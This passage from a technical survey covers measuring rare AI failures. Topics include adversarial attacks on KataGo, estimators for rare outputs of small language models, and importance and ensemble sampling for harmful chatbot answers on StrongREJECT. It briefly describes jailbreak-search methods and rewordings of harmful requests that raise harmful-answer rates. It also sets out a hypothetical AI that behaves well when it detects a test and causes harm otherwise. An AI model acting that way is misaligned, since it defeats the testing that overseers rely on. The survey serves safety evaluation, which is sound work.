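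The vision transformer results rule out the convolutional design as the sole cause. The 467% compute figure is high mostly because the victim took little compute to train and the attack's total includes the training of the original adversary. Retraining that adversary took less compute than training the victim. Even before retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against this network at 512 visits, though it had never been trained against it.

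The defences did make attacks require more computation, particularly against victims that search many positions per move. The separately trained adversary in the table won 4% of games once its victim searched 4,096 positions per move. Nine rounds of training also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the undefended version won 66% of games against the defended one. Similarly, Gleave (2022) reports in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* that training a victim against a varied population of opponents doesn't prevent the attack but increases the computation it requires.

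### A failure rate depends on the opponents

These experiments show that even a superhuman policy can still have severe failures after extensive self-play. An idealized form of self-play would in theory end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a policy that only meets opponents like itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistakes. KataGo had been available to many enthusiasts and professionals since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

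The 97% win rate is a valid failure probability, but only for games against one adversary. Suppose KataGo loses 97% of games to people who use the cyclic attack and one game in 10,000 to everybody else. Its overall loss rate is then about one in 10,000 if one opponent in a million uses the attack, and about 1% if one in 100 does. The experiments measured how often the attack wins, but not what fraction of opponents would use it.

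KataGo looks much stronger against strong opponents who don't use the attack. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat a newer version of it two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. The result surprised observers because KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who had the same head start. The researcher who used the cyclic attack had won while giving the program a nine-stone head start.

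### Is the worst case the right measure?

If opponents adapt, the past frequency of a failure is a poor predictor of its future frequency. The cyclic attack was presumably almost absent from KataGo's games until researchers published it, and then players could copy it. An attacker doesn't draw a strategy at random, so the effort needed to find a working strategy matters far more than the fraction of strategies that work. An attacker may not need access to the system under attack, since a strategy learned on an open program can work on a closed one.

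A repair should be tested against attackers who know about it. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), language models wrote defences for a password-guarding game, and none of the attackers tested could extract the password. But those attackers already existed when the models wrote the defences, and Go shows that a defence can pass such a test and still lose to new attackers. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses a more demanding test, in which the AI attacker can read the defender's software patch before trying to get around it.

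Exploitability, a measure from game theory, is how much better the best possible opponent does against a policy than against perfect play. The best possible opponent would win half its games against a perfect Go player if it played black and white equally often. An adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Tseng and colleagues also define a policy's robustness as the least compute that can train an adversary to beat it at a chosen rate. The compute used in any attack that reaches that rate is an upper limit on the policy's robustness.

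The worst case can also be too harsh a standard. Gleave and colleagues study only games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because in cooperative tasks such as driving even the best possible policy may be exploitable. No self-driving car can avoid every driver determined to ram it, and someone deciding whether to allow the car on ordinary roads still needs to know how often other drivers behave dangerously.

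A more basic objection is that the search has no natural stopping point, since an adversary may fail only because the search was poor. During the nine rounds of training in Go, three of the intermediate networks seemed fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them had poor win rates. The final adversary later beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in local minima. Two separately trained adversaries also had little success against the final network at 4,096 visits, but the adversary from the last round won 59% of games at the same setting. A tester who had trained only the first two might have declared the network safe at that level of search.

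A simple model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows that such a search can become very slow near its end, even without local minima. A tester samples at random from *N* possible attacks, and the developer blocks each working attack as soon as the tester finds it. When *k* working attacks remain, finding the next one takes *N*/*k* trials on average. If there are 1,000 attacks and all of them work initially, the tester finds half of them in about 690 trials, but the last one alone takes another 1,000 on average. If 1,000 trials in a row miss that last attack, the 3/*n* rule correctly puts the share of attacks that still work below 0.3%, but an adaptive opponent can still succeed with the one that remains.

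The search ends much sooner if each repair covers a whole family of attacks. With ten families of 100 attacks each, finding and repairing everything takes about 29 trials on average, compared with about 7,500 if each repair covers only one attack. Retraining KataGo on some of the cyclic attacks did not protect it from the rest, although they look like a single family to a human player.

Tseng and colleagues recommend attack methods that use less compute and produce a greater variety of adversaries. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one alternative, MADRID, which trains no adversary and instead searches for a diverse collection of game situations in which the victim does badly. This variety makes it less likely to get stuck than a search that follows a single line of improvement.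 Even so, a search that finds nothing shows only that the method failed to beat that victim with that much compute.

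## Small language models whose true failure rates are known

Comparing search methods fairly requires policies whose failure rates are already known. The simulator studies had only a handful of known rates for each policy. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) obtained almost 6,000 known rates by using language models small enough to run billions of times. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

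The models are transformers with one, two or four layers. Each model reads a string of about 20 to 35 tokens and computes a score, called a logit, for each of 48,262 possible next tokens. It then outputs the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness is in the input. A model "fails" when it outputs one particular target token. These tokens are harmless, but they stand in for harmful outputs because researchers can measure how often they occur.

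Each of the eight input distributions draws its tokens independently. One produces random hexadecimal characters, another English words in no particular order, and another a spelling pattern ("A for", "R for" and so on) with random words in the blanks. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted how often it output each token. For each pair of model and distribution, they then chose up to 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

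Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. With that budget, plain Monte Carlo has a more than 99% chance of never producing an output that occurs once in 10 million runs.

The reference values aren't exact either. Parulekar and Liu calculate that a token with a one-in-a-billion probability appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its measured probability a standard error of about 48%. At one in 100 million, the standard error is 15%.

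### Sampling inputs that favour the target

Two of the four methods are forms of importance sampling. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, gradually changes how likely each token is at each position:

1. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal distribution, starting with the input distribution itself, and record the weighted share that produces the target.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's logit for each input. This approximates how much the logit would change if a different token stood at a given position.
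3. Average the gradients, including those from earlier rounds, to get a score for every token at every position.
4. Multiply each token's original probability by e^(score/*T*), where *T* is a constant, and rescale the results to add up to one.
5. Repeat for 256 rounds and average the estimates.

If *T* is 1, a token that raises the logit by 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token that has no effect. The importance weights are easy to compute because the probability of an input is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

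But this proposal samples each token independently, so it can't represent a relationship between tokens. Suppose the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens are the same, and each is one of 1,000 equally likely tokens. The proposal can make matches more common only by favouring particular tokens at both positions, which undersamples matches on the other tokens.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling removes this restriction by making the proposal probability of a whole input *x* proportional to *p*(*x*)·e^(logit/*T*). Summing this over all possible inputs is infeasible, so the method takes a random walk. Each step picks a position, uses the gradient to choose a candidate token for it, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule uses only the ratio of the two inputs' proposal probabilities, corrected for how likely the walk is to suggest the change in each direction.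 In the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to its proposal probability. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once and discarded the first third of the steps, which still depended on the starting points.

The step that suggests new tokens comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts to get around a chatbot's safety training. According to Wu and Hilton, any such red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can compute the importance weights.

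### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

The other two methods never need to see the target token. Gaussian Logit Difference records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on ordinary inputs, then fits a normal distribution to the shortfall. If the average shortfall is 12 and its standard deviation is 2, the target is six standard deviations away, which gives a probability of about one in a billion. With a standard deviation of 2.2 the answer would be 25 times higher, so a slightly wrong fit makes a large difference. (The version tested uses a similar formula with constants fitted to the known answers.)

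Quadratic Logit Decomposition gets more out of the same ordinary inputs. It works with the model's last activations, 512 numbers from which the model computes all the logits:

1. Record the activations for 65,536 inputs, then rescale them so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations.
2. Find the shortest vector in this rescaled space that makes the model output the target.
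3. Split each recorded activation into its component along that vector and the remainder.
4. Combine every component with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and report the share that would produce the target.

For each remainder, the components that produce the target form a single interval, so the method can count them by sorting instead of going through all 4.3 billion combinations.

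Suppose the target appears only when the component and the remainder are both unusually large, and each is that large once in 10,000 inputs, independently of the other. Plain sampling then needs about 100 million inputs to see the target once. Recombination needs only about 10,000, because the large component and the large remainder can come from separate inputs. If the target depends on the component alone, recombination needs as many inputs as plain sampling. Wu and Hilton also work out a case where one part counts twice as much as the other, and there recombination needs about 28,000 inputs for an equally rare target.

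The method's weakness is that it assumes the component and the remainder are independent. They can still depend on each other after rescaling removes their correlation. If large components only occur with small remainders, the method counts combinations that never happen and overestimates the probability. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy improved before levelling off, still worse than importance sampling, because the error from this assumption remained.

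### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Squared error is a poor score here. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability as one in a million gives about the same squared error as being 10% off on a probability of one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability *P* and the estimate *E*:

loss = *P*/*E* − ln(*P*/*E*) − 1

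An exact estimate has a loss of zero. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. At a factor of 100, the losses are 3.6 and 94, so the formula penalizes underestimates much more heavily. It is also a proper scoring rule, so someone who is unsure of the probability minimizes their expected loss by reporting the mean of their beliefs about it.

The formula divides by the estimate *E*, so a single estimate of zero would make a method's average loss infinite. Importance sampling returns zero whenever none of the sampled inputs produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore replace every estimate *x* with *ax*^*c* + *b*, which turns a zero into *b*. They choose the three constants separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the loss, and score each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

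The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row gives every token the same estimate, the best single constant.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token gradients | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

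Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on average. The token gradients did best on the smallest model and the random walk did best on the larger two, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The methods' relative performance varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk had a loss of 0.55 on the spelling pattern, compared with 2.30 for the token gradients. On random Spanish text, its loss was 2.19, compared with 1.66 for the token gradients and 1.77 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, an extrapolation method.

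Even the best methods were not very accurate. An estimate 11 times too high or nearly four times too low would have a loss of 1.48. More advanced sampling might do better. The Alignment Research Center's summary of the study, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, mentions splitting and another method that the team didn't try because it was more interested in extrapolation.

### Removing the correction changes the winner

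Parulekar and Liu object that fitting *a*, *b* and *c* requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real test. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero, so that it can score the raw estimates:

loss = *P*^(*α*−2) · ∫ (*t* − *P*)/(*t* + *ε*)^*α* d*t*, with *t* running from *P* to *E*

The integral adds up a penalty from the true value to the estimate. A larger *α* increases the penalty near zero, so it penalizes underestimates more. At *α* = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both have a loss of about 3. At *α* = 2 and *ε* = 0, the formula is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss.

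The small constant *ε* keeps the loss finite and determines how large it is when a method estimates zero. With the value that Parulekar and Liu use at *α* = 1.5, an estimate of zero for a token with a probability of one in 10 million has a loss of about 330. If *ε* were 100 times smaller, the loss would be about 3,400. The absolute scores of methods that often return zero therefore depend heavily on *ε*.

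They also add a fifth method, which applies splitting to the model's activations. It fits a distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs. It starts with 2,000 recorded activations and scores each by how close the target's logit comes to the highest logit. It then proceeds like the splitting described earlier, keeping the top 40% in each round and using the fitted distribution to guide the small random moves. Estimating a probability of one in 100 million takes about 20 rounds. Small moves are possible because activations are continuous, whereas the smallest possible change to text is a whole token.

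The next table gives the average losses without any correction. Lower is again better.

| Method | *α* = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | *α* = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Token gradients | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
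| Activation splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

The two importance sampling methods went from first to last, mainly because they often return zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's correction had turned those zeros into reasonable guesses. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results.)

Of the other two methods, activation splitting does better or about as well when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better when underestimates are penalized more. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which helps it avoid the heavier penalty. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a tester looking for catastrophic risks might prefer it, while someone who has to investigate every alarm might not.

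This tendency to overestimate isn't a dependable safety margin, though. At *α* = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition had an average loss of about 14,600 on the two-layer model's hexadecimal inputs. Overestimates can't produce a loss that large, so the method must have underestimated at least one token's probability by a factor of more than 10,000.

### Repeatable but wrong

Parulekar and Liu ran both activation methods five times on each of 264 targets. For activation splitting, the repeated estimates typically varied by no more than about 25%. But the average error varied far more from token to token, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of between 5 and more than 1,000, depending on the model and input distribution. As in the earlier two-region example, a tester can't detect these errors by checking whether repeated estimates agree.

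Most of the error seems to come from the fitted distribution. In a test with 12 hexadecimal targets, activation splitting gave an estimate at least 1,000 times too low for one target. When Parulekar and Liu replaced the heavy-tailed distribution with a normal one, 11 of the 12 estimates were that low. They found no sign that the small steps explored poorly. Splitting had computed the probability of failure under the fitted distribution, which didn't match the model's real activations in the tail.

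The splitting method is also slow. On the two-layer model it took 408 seconds per token, compared with 1.3 seconds for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and one to two minutes for the importance sampling methods. One estimate takes as many arithmetic operations as roughly 8 million plain runs of the model. Each plain run can be used for every target at once, but splitting needs a separate estimate for each, so estimating all 256 targets takes roughly half as many operations as the 4.3 billion plain runs that produced the reference values. Splitting would compare better on a large model, where a full run takes far more computation than a step in the last activations, but Parulekar and Liu tested only these small models.

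The test bed is also limited. Real prompts aren't strings of independent tokens, and a developer worried about a single token could block it. Wu and Hilton acknowledge both points and say the failures people worry about probably involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### The case for estimating without a search

The Alignment Research Center still prefers extrapolation, even though it performed worse in the original comparison, because importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if it draws at least one failing input. Importance sampling is therefore at least as hard as finding a failure, and some failures may be practically impossible to find.

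Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that hashes its input with SHA-256 and outputs the result, a scrambled string of 256 bits. No computer can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. But the hash behaves like 256 coin tosses, so it is easy to estimate that each value has a probability of about one in 2²⁵⁶.

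The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same reasoning to an AI system that behaves well whenever it detects a test and causes harm otherwise. If the system mistakes a test for real use only once in a trillion tests, a red team will probably never see the mistake. An estimate based on the system's internal structure might still reveal that the harmful behaviour is possible. The estimate could be rough, because a system that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe should do so far more often than a harmless one would by accident.

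The structure can be as simple as a list of conditions. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the failure has a probability of one in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while observing the failure itself would take about 10¹⁸.

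Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding failing inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Training with an estimate that needs no failing inputs could reduce the probability of failures that nobody has found.

### Objections

Multiplying probabilities is safe only if the conditions are independent. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example with 20 internal features, each active on one input in 100, where a catastrophe requires all 20 at once. Multiplication gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single cause activates all 20 together, the true probability is one in 100, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10³⁸.

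The Alignment Research Center raises a related problem with its own proposal to estimate the distribution of activations one layer at a time. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes the same function again and checks that the answers match, which they always do. A layer-by-layer estimate doesn't preserve how the first answer depends on the input, so it treats the two answers as independent coin tosses and gives a match a probability of 50%.

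A more basic problem, which the two activation methods above share, is that fitted activations may not correspond to any possible input. If the estimator allows impossible activations, its estimate can be completely wrong for a model that checks its own calculations for consistency. An estimator restricted to possible activations is in effect sampling inputs again, so it can find a positive probability only by finding a failure. The center suggests tracking summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, without requiring them to correspond to a complete distribution.

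Computing the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard, so probably no fast method can estimate it accurately in every case. The center replies that it doesn't need to handle every case, because training found the model's weights with a limited amount of computation. It hopes, but hasn't proved, that an estimator that follows the training process will have access to whatever information put a dangerous behaviour in the model.

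Even a perfect estimator would depend on its judge and input distribution. If a harmful system misbehaves only when it detects a particular future event, and the testers' distribution gives that event no probability, the estimate will be zero.

### Reading the probability off the weights

Since 2025 the center has concentrated on a more precise goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network has a short explanation of its structure that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. If the conjecture holds, the center expects the algorithm to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks.

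*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) approximates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs. The method applies to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to each result. The method describes the distribution of activations by its cumulants, which are the averages, variances and correlations, followed by higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution. It calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, dropping those above a chosen order, and obtains the average output from the final layer.

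To test this on rare events, Wu and colleagues made the last layer output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They compared the method with about 5,700 plain samples, which take a similar amount of computation. For probabilities below about one in 5,700, this number of plain samples gives a larger typical error than always guessing zero. The new method's relative error was still below 30% at probabilities around one in 570,000, where plain sampling would need more than 6 million samples to be as accurate. The method outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities approached one in 57 million.

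These networks had four layers with 256 units each. In tests of the ordinary average output, the method's advantage over sampling shrank as the networks got deeper, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations, not running time. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimized the code, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026).

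The main limitation is that the weights are random. In such a network the higher-order terms tend to be small, so dropping them causes little error. Training can make a few of them large, and a rare failure might depend on those. The Alignment Research Center compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be an algorithm that keeps a record of which terms matter and updates it after each change to the weights during training. By late 2025 the center had made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer had been trained.

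## Estimating how often one prompt produces a harmful answer

Unlike the small models in the last section, which always give the same output for the same input, a chatbot samples its words at random. Even one prompt therefore has some probability of producing a harmful answer, and you can learn very little about that probability from a single test answer.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. None of the requests uses a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training). Each model first answered every request once, always choosing the most likely next token, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. A small language model trained to grade such answers scored each one from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more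 counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when asked once | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from 5 requests to about 230. The 74% is a share of requests, so it is a poor measure of how often the model fails. A request counts once whether the model answers it harmfully half the time or once in 10,000 tries. The other 26% of requests may just have lower failure probabilities, since a harmful answer with a probability of one in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples.

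The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Drawing 10,000 samples for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. Their proposal distribution is the same model with its internal activations shifted so that it refuses less often. The importance weights are easy to calculate because language models compute the probability of every token they write.

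Suppose the original model starts to comply with a request once in 10,000 tries, the shifted version does so half the time, and the two write identically after that. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0002. If 500 of 1,000 samples are harmful, the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 10,000.

In practice the two versions always differ in the probabilities they assign to tokens, and small differences multiply over an answer. If the shifted version makes each of 200 tokens 5% less likely than the original does, the answer's weight grows by a factor of about 28,500. Angell and colleagues limit this growth by switching to the original model after a set number of tokens, so that later tokens don't affect the weight, and by blending the two models' probabilities at each token.

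Blending the original model into each token's probabilities limits the importance weights less than drawing some whole samples from the original model. If half of the samples come from the original model, every weight is at most 2. Taking half of each token's probability from the original model only limits the weight to 2 per token, or about 10⁶⁰ over 200 tokens.

The proposal has three settings: the strength of the shift, the point where the original model takes over, and the blending proportion. Angell and colleagues choose them with a version of the cross-entropy method. They sample answers to 10% of the requests under randomly chosen settings and reweight the harmful ones to reflect their probability under the original model. They then pick the settings that make those weighted answers most probable, and use the same settings for every request. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) object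 in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this approach needs examples of the failure to begin with, which may be hard to get.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match plain Monte Carlo with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. But they computed the reference values from 10,000 plain Monte Carlo samples per request, which would contain only one harmful answer on average at that probability. They also excluded requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer, so a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 was included only if plain sampling overestimated that rate at least tenfold. The claimed saving is best supported for rates of one in 1,000 and above, where the reference values are based on ten or more harmful answers.

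### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues then had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

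Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but a large difference remained under plain sampling. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

The smallest estimates are harder to trust. For another request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was 5 in a trillion. At that rate, a tester would need about 200 billion plain samples to expect one harmful answer. The true rate could also be much higher. If the shifted model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original model is most likely to give, the estimate will usually be too low, as in the earlier two-region example.

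A failure probability for one prompt is thus a poor guide to how the model handles the request in general. If people used the original xenophobia request and its 25 rewordings equally often, the worst rewording alone would bring Llama's average failure probability to about 1%, some 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. (Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to forecast the worst failure probability among untested prompts, a problem for extreme value theory.)

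### Copying promising half-written answers

Liu and colleagues avoid a less safe model altogether. In their method, weighted ensemble sampling, the original model writes every token, and the tester decides which half-written answers deserve more continuations:

1. Start *N* blank answers, each with a weight of 1/*N*.
2. Let the model extend each answer by a few tokens.
3. Sort the answers into groups that seem to have similar prospects of ending in failure.
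4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing answers from the group at random, in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 half-written answers look ordinary and ten look suspicious. The suspicious group has a total weight of 0.01. After copying, it has 500 answers with a weight of 0.00002 each. If 1% of them end in failure, about five failures contribute 0.0001 to the estimate. Plain sampling would continue each of the ten suspicious answers once and find a failure in only about one test in ten. (The 500 copies are less informative than 500 independent answers, because they come from at most ten originals.)

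The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, even a random one. To prove this, Liu and colleagues multiply each unfinished answer's weight by its unknown chance of ending in failure and sum the results. At the start, this total equals the failure probability, because all the answers are blank and their weights sum to one. Adding tokens doesn't change the total on average, because an answer's chance of failure is the average of its chances after each possible continuation.

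Copying also leaves the weighted total chance of failure unchanged on average. Suppose a group has a weight of 0.01, half of it on answers with a 2% chance of failure and half on answers with none. An answer drawn from the group has an average chance of 1%, so the group contributes 0.0001 on average whether it gets five places or 500. At the end, each answer has either failed or not, so its chance is 1 or 0 and the total is the estimate. The proof requires only that every group containing an answer keeps at least one place and that the grouping uses no future information.

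Copying adds little error if the answers in a group have similar chances of failure. It adds a lot if one dangerous answer shares a group with many harmless ones, because the random draw may drop the dangerous one. Liu and colleagues group early text by the model's internal activations, because the first few words of an answer seldom contain anything harmful for the judge to grade. They switch to grouping by the judge's grade later.

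### A retest with wide spreads

Liu and colleagues compared their method with Angell and colleagues' on the toxic-story task, using a small model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, they estimated a failure probability of 1.24 in 100,000 from about a million plain samples. They then gave each method 14,336 samples per run and compared the results across 40 random seeds.

The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation across seeds, both per 100,000. The gain is the number of samples plain Monte Carlo needs divided by the number the method needs for the same accuracy. The figures for plain Monte Carlo and the gain for Angell and colleagues' method are calculated here with the formula Liu and colleagues use for their own.

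| Method | Average estimate | Spread between seeds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1.24 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's grade only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, best combination | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Even the best of several combinations of activations and grades only halved the number of samples needed, and its typical error in a single run was larger than the probability it was estimating. Another combination had a gain of 1.0, no better than plain sampling.

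The average estimates are less decisive than they look because individual runs vary so widely. An average over 40 runs is still uncertain by about 0.3 for the best combination and 0.6 for Angell and colleagues' method, so both are consistent with the reference. The reference also has an error of about 28%, since it is based on about 13 toxic stories.

Both methods are still more useful than plain sampling for finding out whether the failure can happen at all. A plain test of 14,336 samples would find no toxic story 84% of the time, while Angell and colleagues' method returned zero in about 11% of runs and the best weighted ensemble in about 3%.

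The second comparison used StrongREJECT requests and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and only five seeds. The last column shows the spread expected from plain Monte Carlo with the same number of samples, calculated from the reference rate.

| Type of request | Reference rate | Angell and colleagues | Weighted ensemble | Plain spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% ± 0.63 | 2.23% ± 0.52 | ± 0.50 |
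| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% ± 0.72 | 3.19% ± 0.76 | ± 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% ± 0.13 | 0.31% ± 0.07 | ± 0.16 |

The weighted ensemble came closer to the reference each time, but these failures are not very rare. For the first two types, plain sampling should have been at least as precise as either method. The weighted ensemble had a clearly smaller spread only on illegal goods, the rarest failure.

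The comparison is also a weak test of Angell and colleagues' approach. On disinformation, 2.34% of the samples from the supposedly less safe model were harmful, compared with 2.59% from the unmodified one. A proposal model that doesn't make failures more common can't reduce the number of samples needed, so this one was probably poorly tuned.

### Changing the definition of harm afterwards

A developer may want to reuse old samples when its safety standard becomes stricter. Liu and colleagues simulated this by lowering the toxicity score at which a story counts as a failure. They set up each method for the original threshold of 5, then used the same samples to estimate failure rates at lower thresholds. The table gives failures per 100,000 stories for another prompt.

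| Threshold | Plain reference | Angell and colleagues | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

At the lowest threshold, the importance sampling estimate was 58% too low. A proposal tuned to produce very toxic stories rarely produces mildly toxic ones, so its samples missed most of the newly included failures. The weighted ensemble, which had kept sampling from the original model, remained accurate. Testers who use importance sampling can tune a new proposal and sample again, but only if they know that the old one no longer fits. The old proposal's estimates still looked plausible and rose, as they should have, each time the threshold was lowered.

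### Reaching for rarer events

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, bring in methods from statistical physics. They work with the distribution

*p*_λ(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · e^(−λ*φ*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is the model's probability of writing answer *x* and *φ*(*x*) is a score. A negative λ favours answers with high scores. They explore it with a random walk, as Wu and Hilton did for inputs. Each step cuts the current answer at a random point and writes a new ending, which the walk is likelier to keep if it scores higher.

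In an example from Dorman and colleagues' conference slides, the prompt is "The sky is" and the score measures how hard the text is to read. A new ending raises the score from −3.86 to 2.26, and the walk always accepts it. The next ending would lower the score to 0.91, and the walk accepts it with 87% probability.

The tester runs such walks at several values of λ, so that some stay near ordinary answers while others reach extreme ones. The normalizing constants of these distributions are unknown, but because the samples overlap, the tester can solve for all the constants together and then combine the samples to estimate probabilities under the original model.

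The slides report an improvement of 10⁸ over direct sampling, but this result concerns the readability or probability of a tiny story model's text, and neither property is harmful. Readability also suits a random walk unusually well, because a story can become harder to read a few words at a time. In Yang and colleagues' tests on events with known probabilities, the method found no cases of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They suggest that gradually changing one answer seldom leads to an isolated group of failures. They also note that Dorman and colleagues had no independent values for checking their rarest estimates.

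Yang and colleagues use importance sampling and train a copy of the model to serve as the proposal distribution. Training requires a surrogate score that rises as the copy gets closer to the failure, but no examples of the failure. A second term in the training objective penalizes the copy for drifting too far from the original.

They describe the error with a formula that separates two problems. If a share *r* of the proposal's samples are failures, the relative variance of an estimate from *N* samples is

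(1/*N*) · [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *χ*²/*r*],

where *χ*² measures how badly the mix of failures in the proposal matches the original model's mix. With 1,000 samples, half of them failures, the error is about 3% if the mix is perfect and about 140% if *χ*² is 1,000. The share of failures is easy to count. The mismatch is not, and Yang and colleagues concede that the weights they observe can't certify that the proposal covers every kind of failure.

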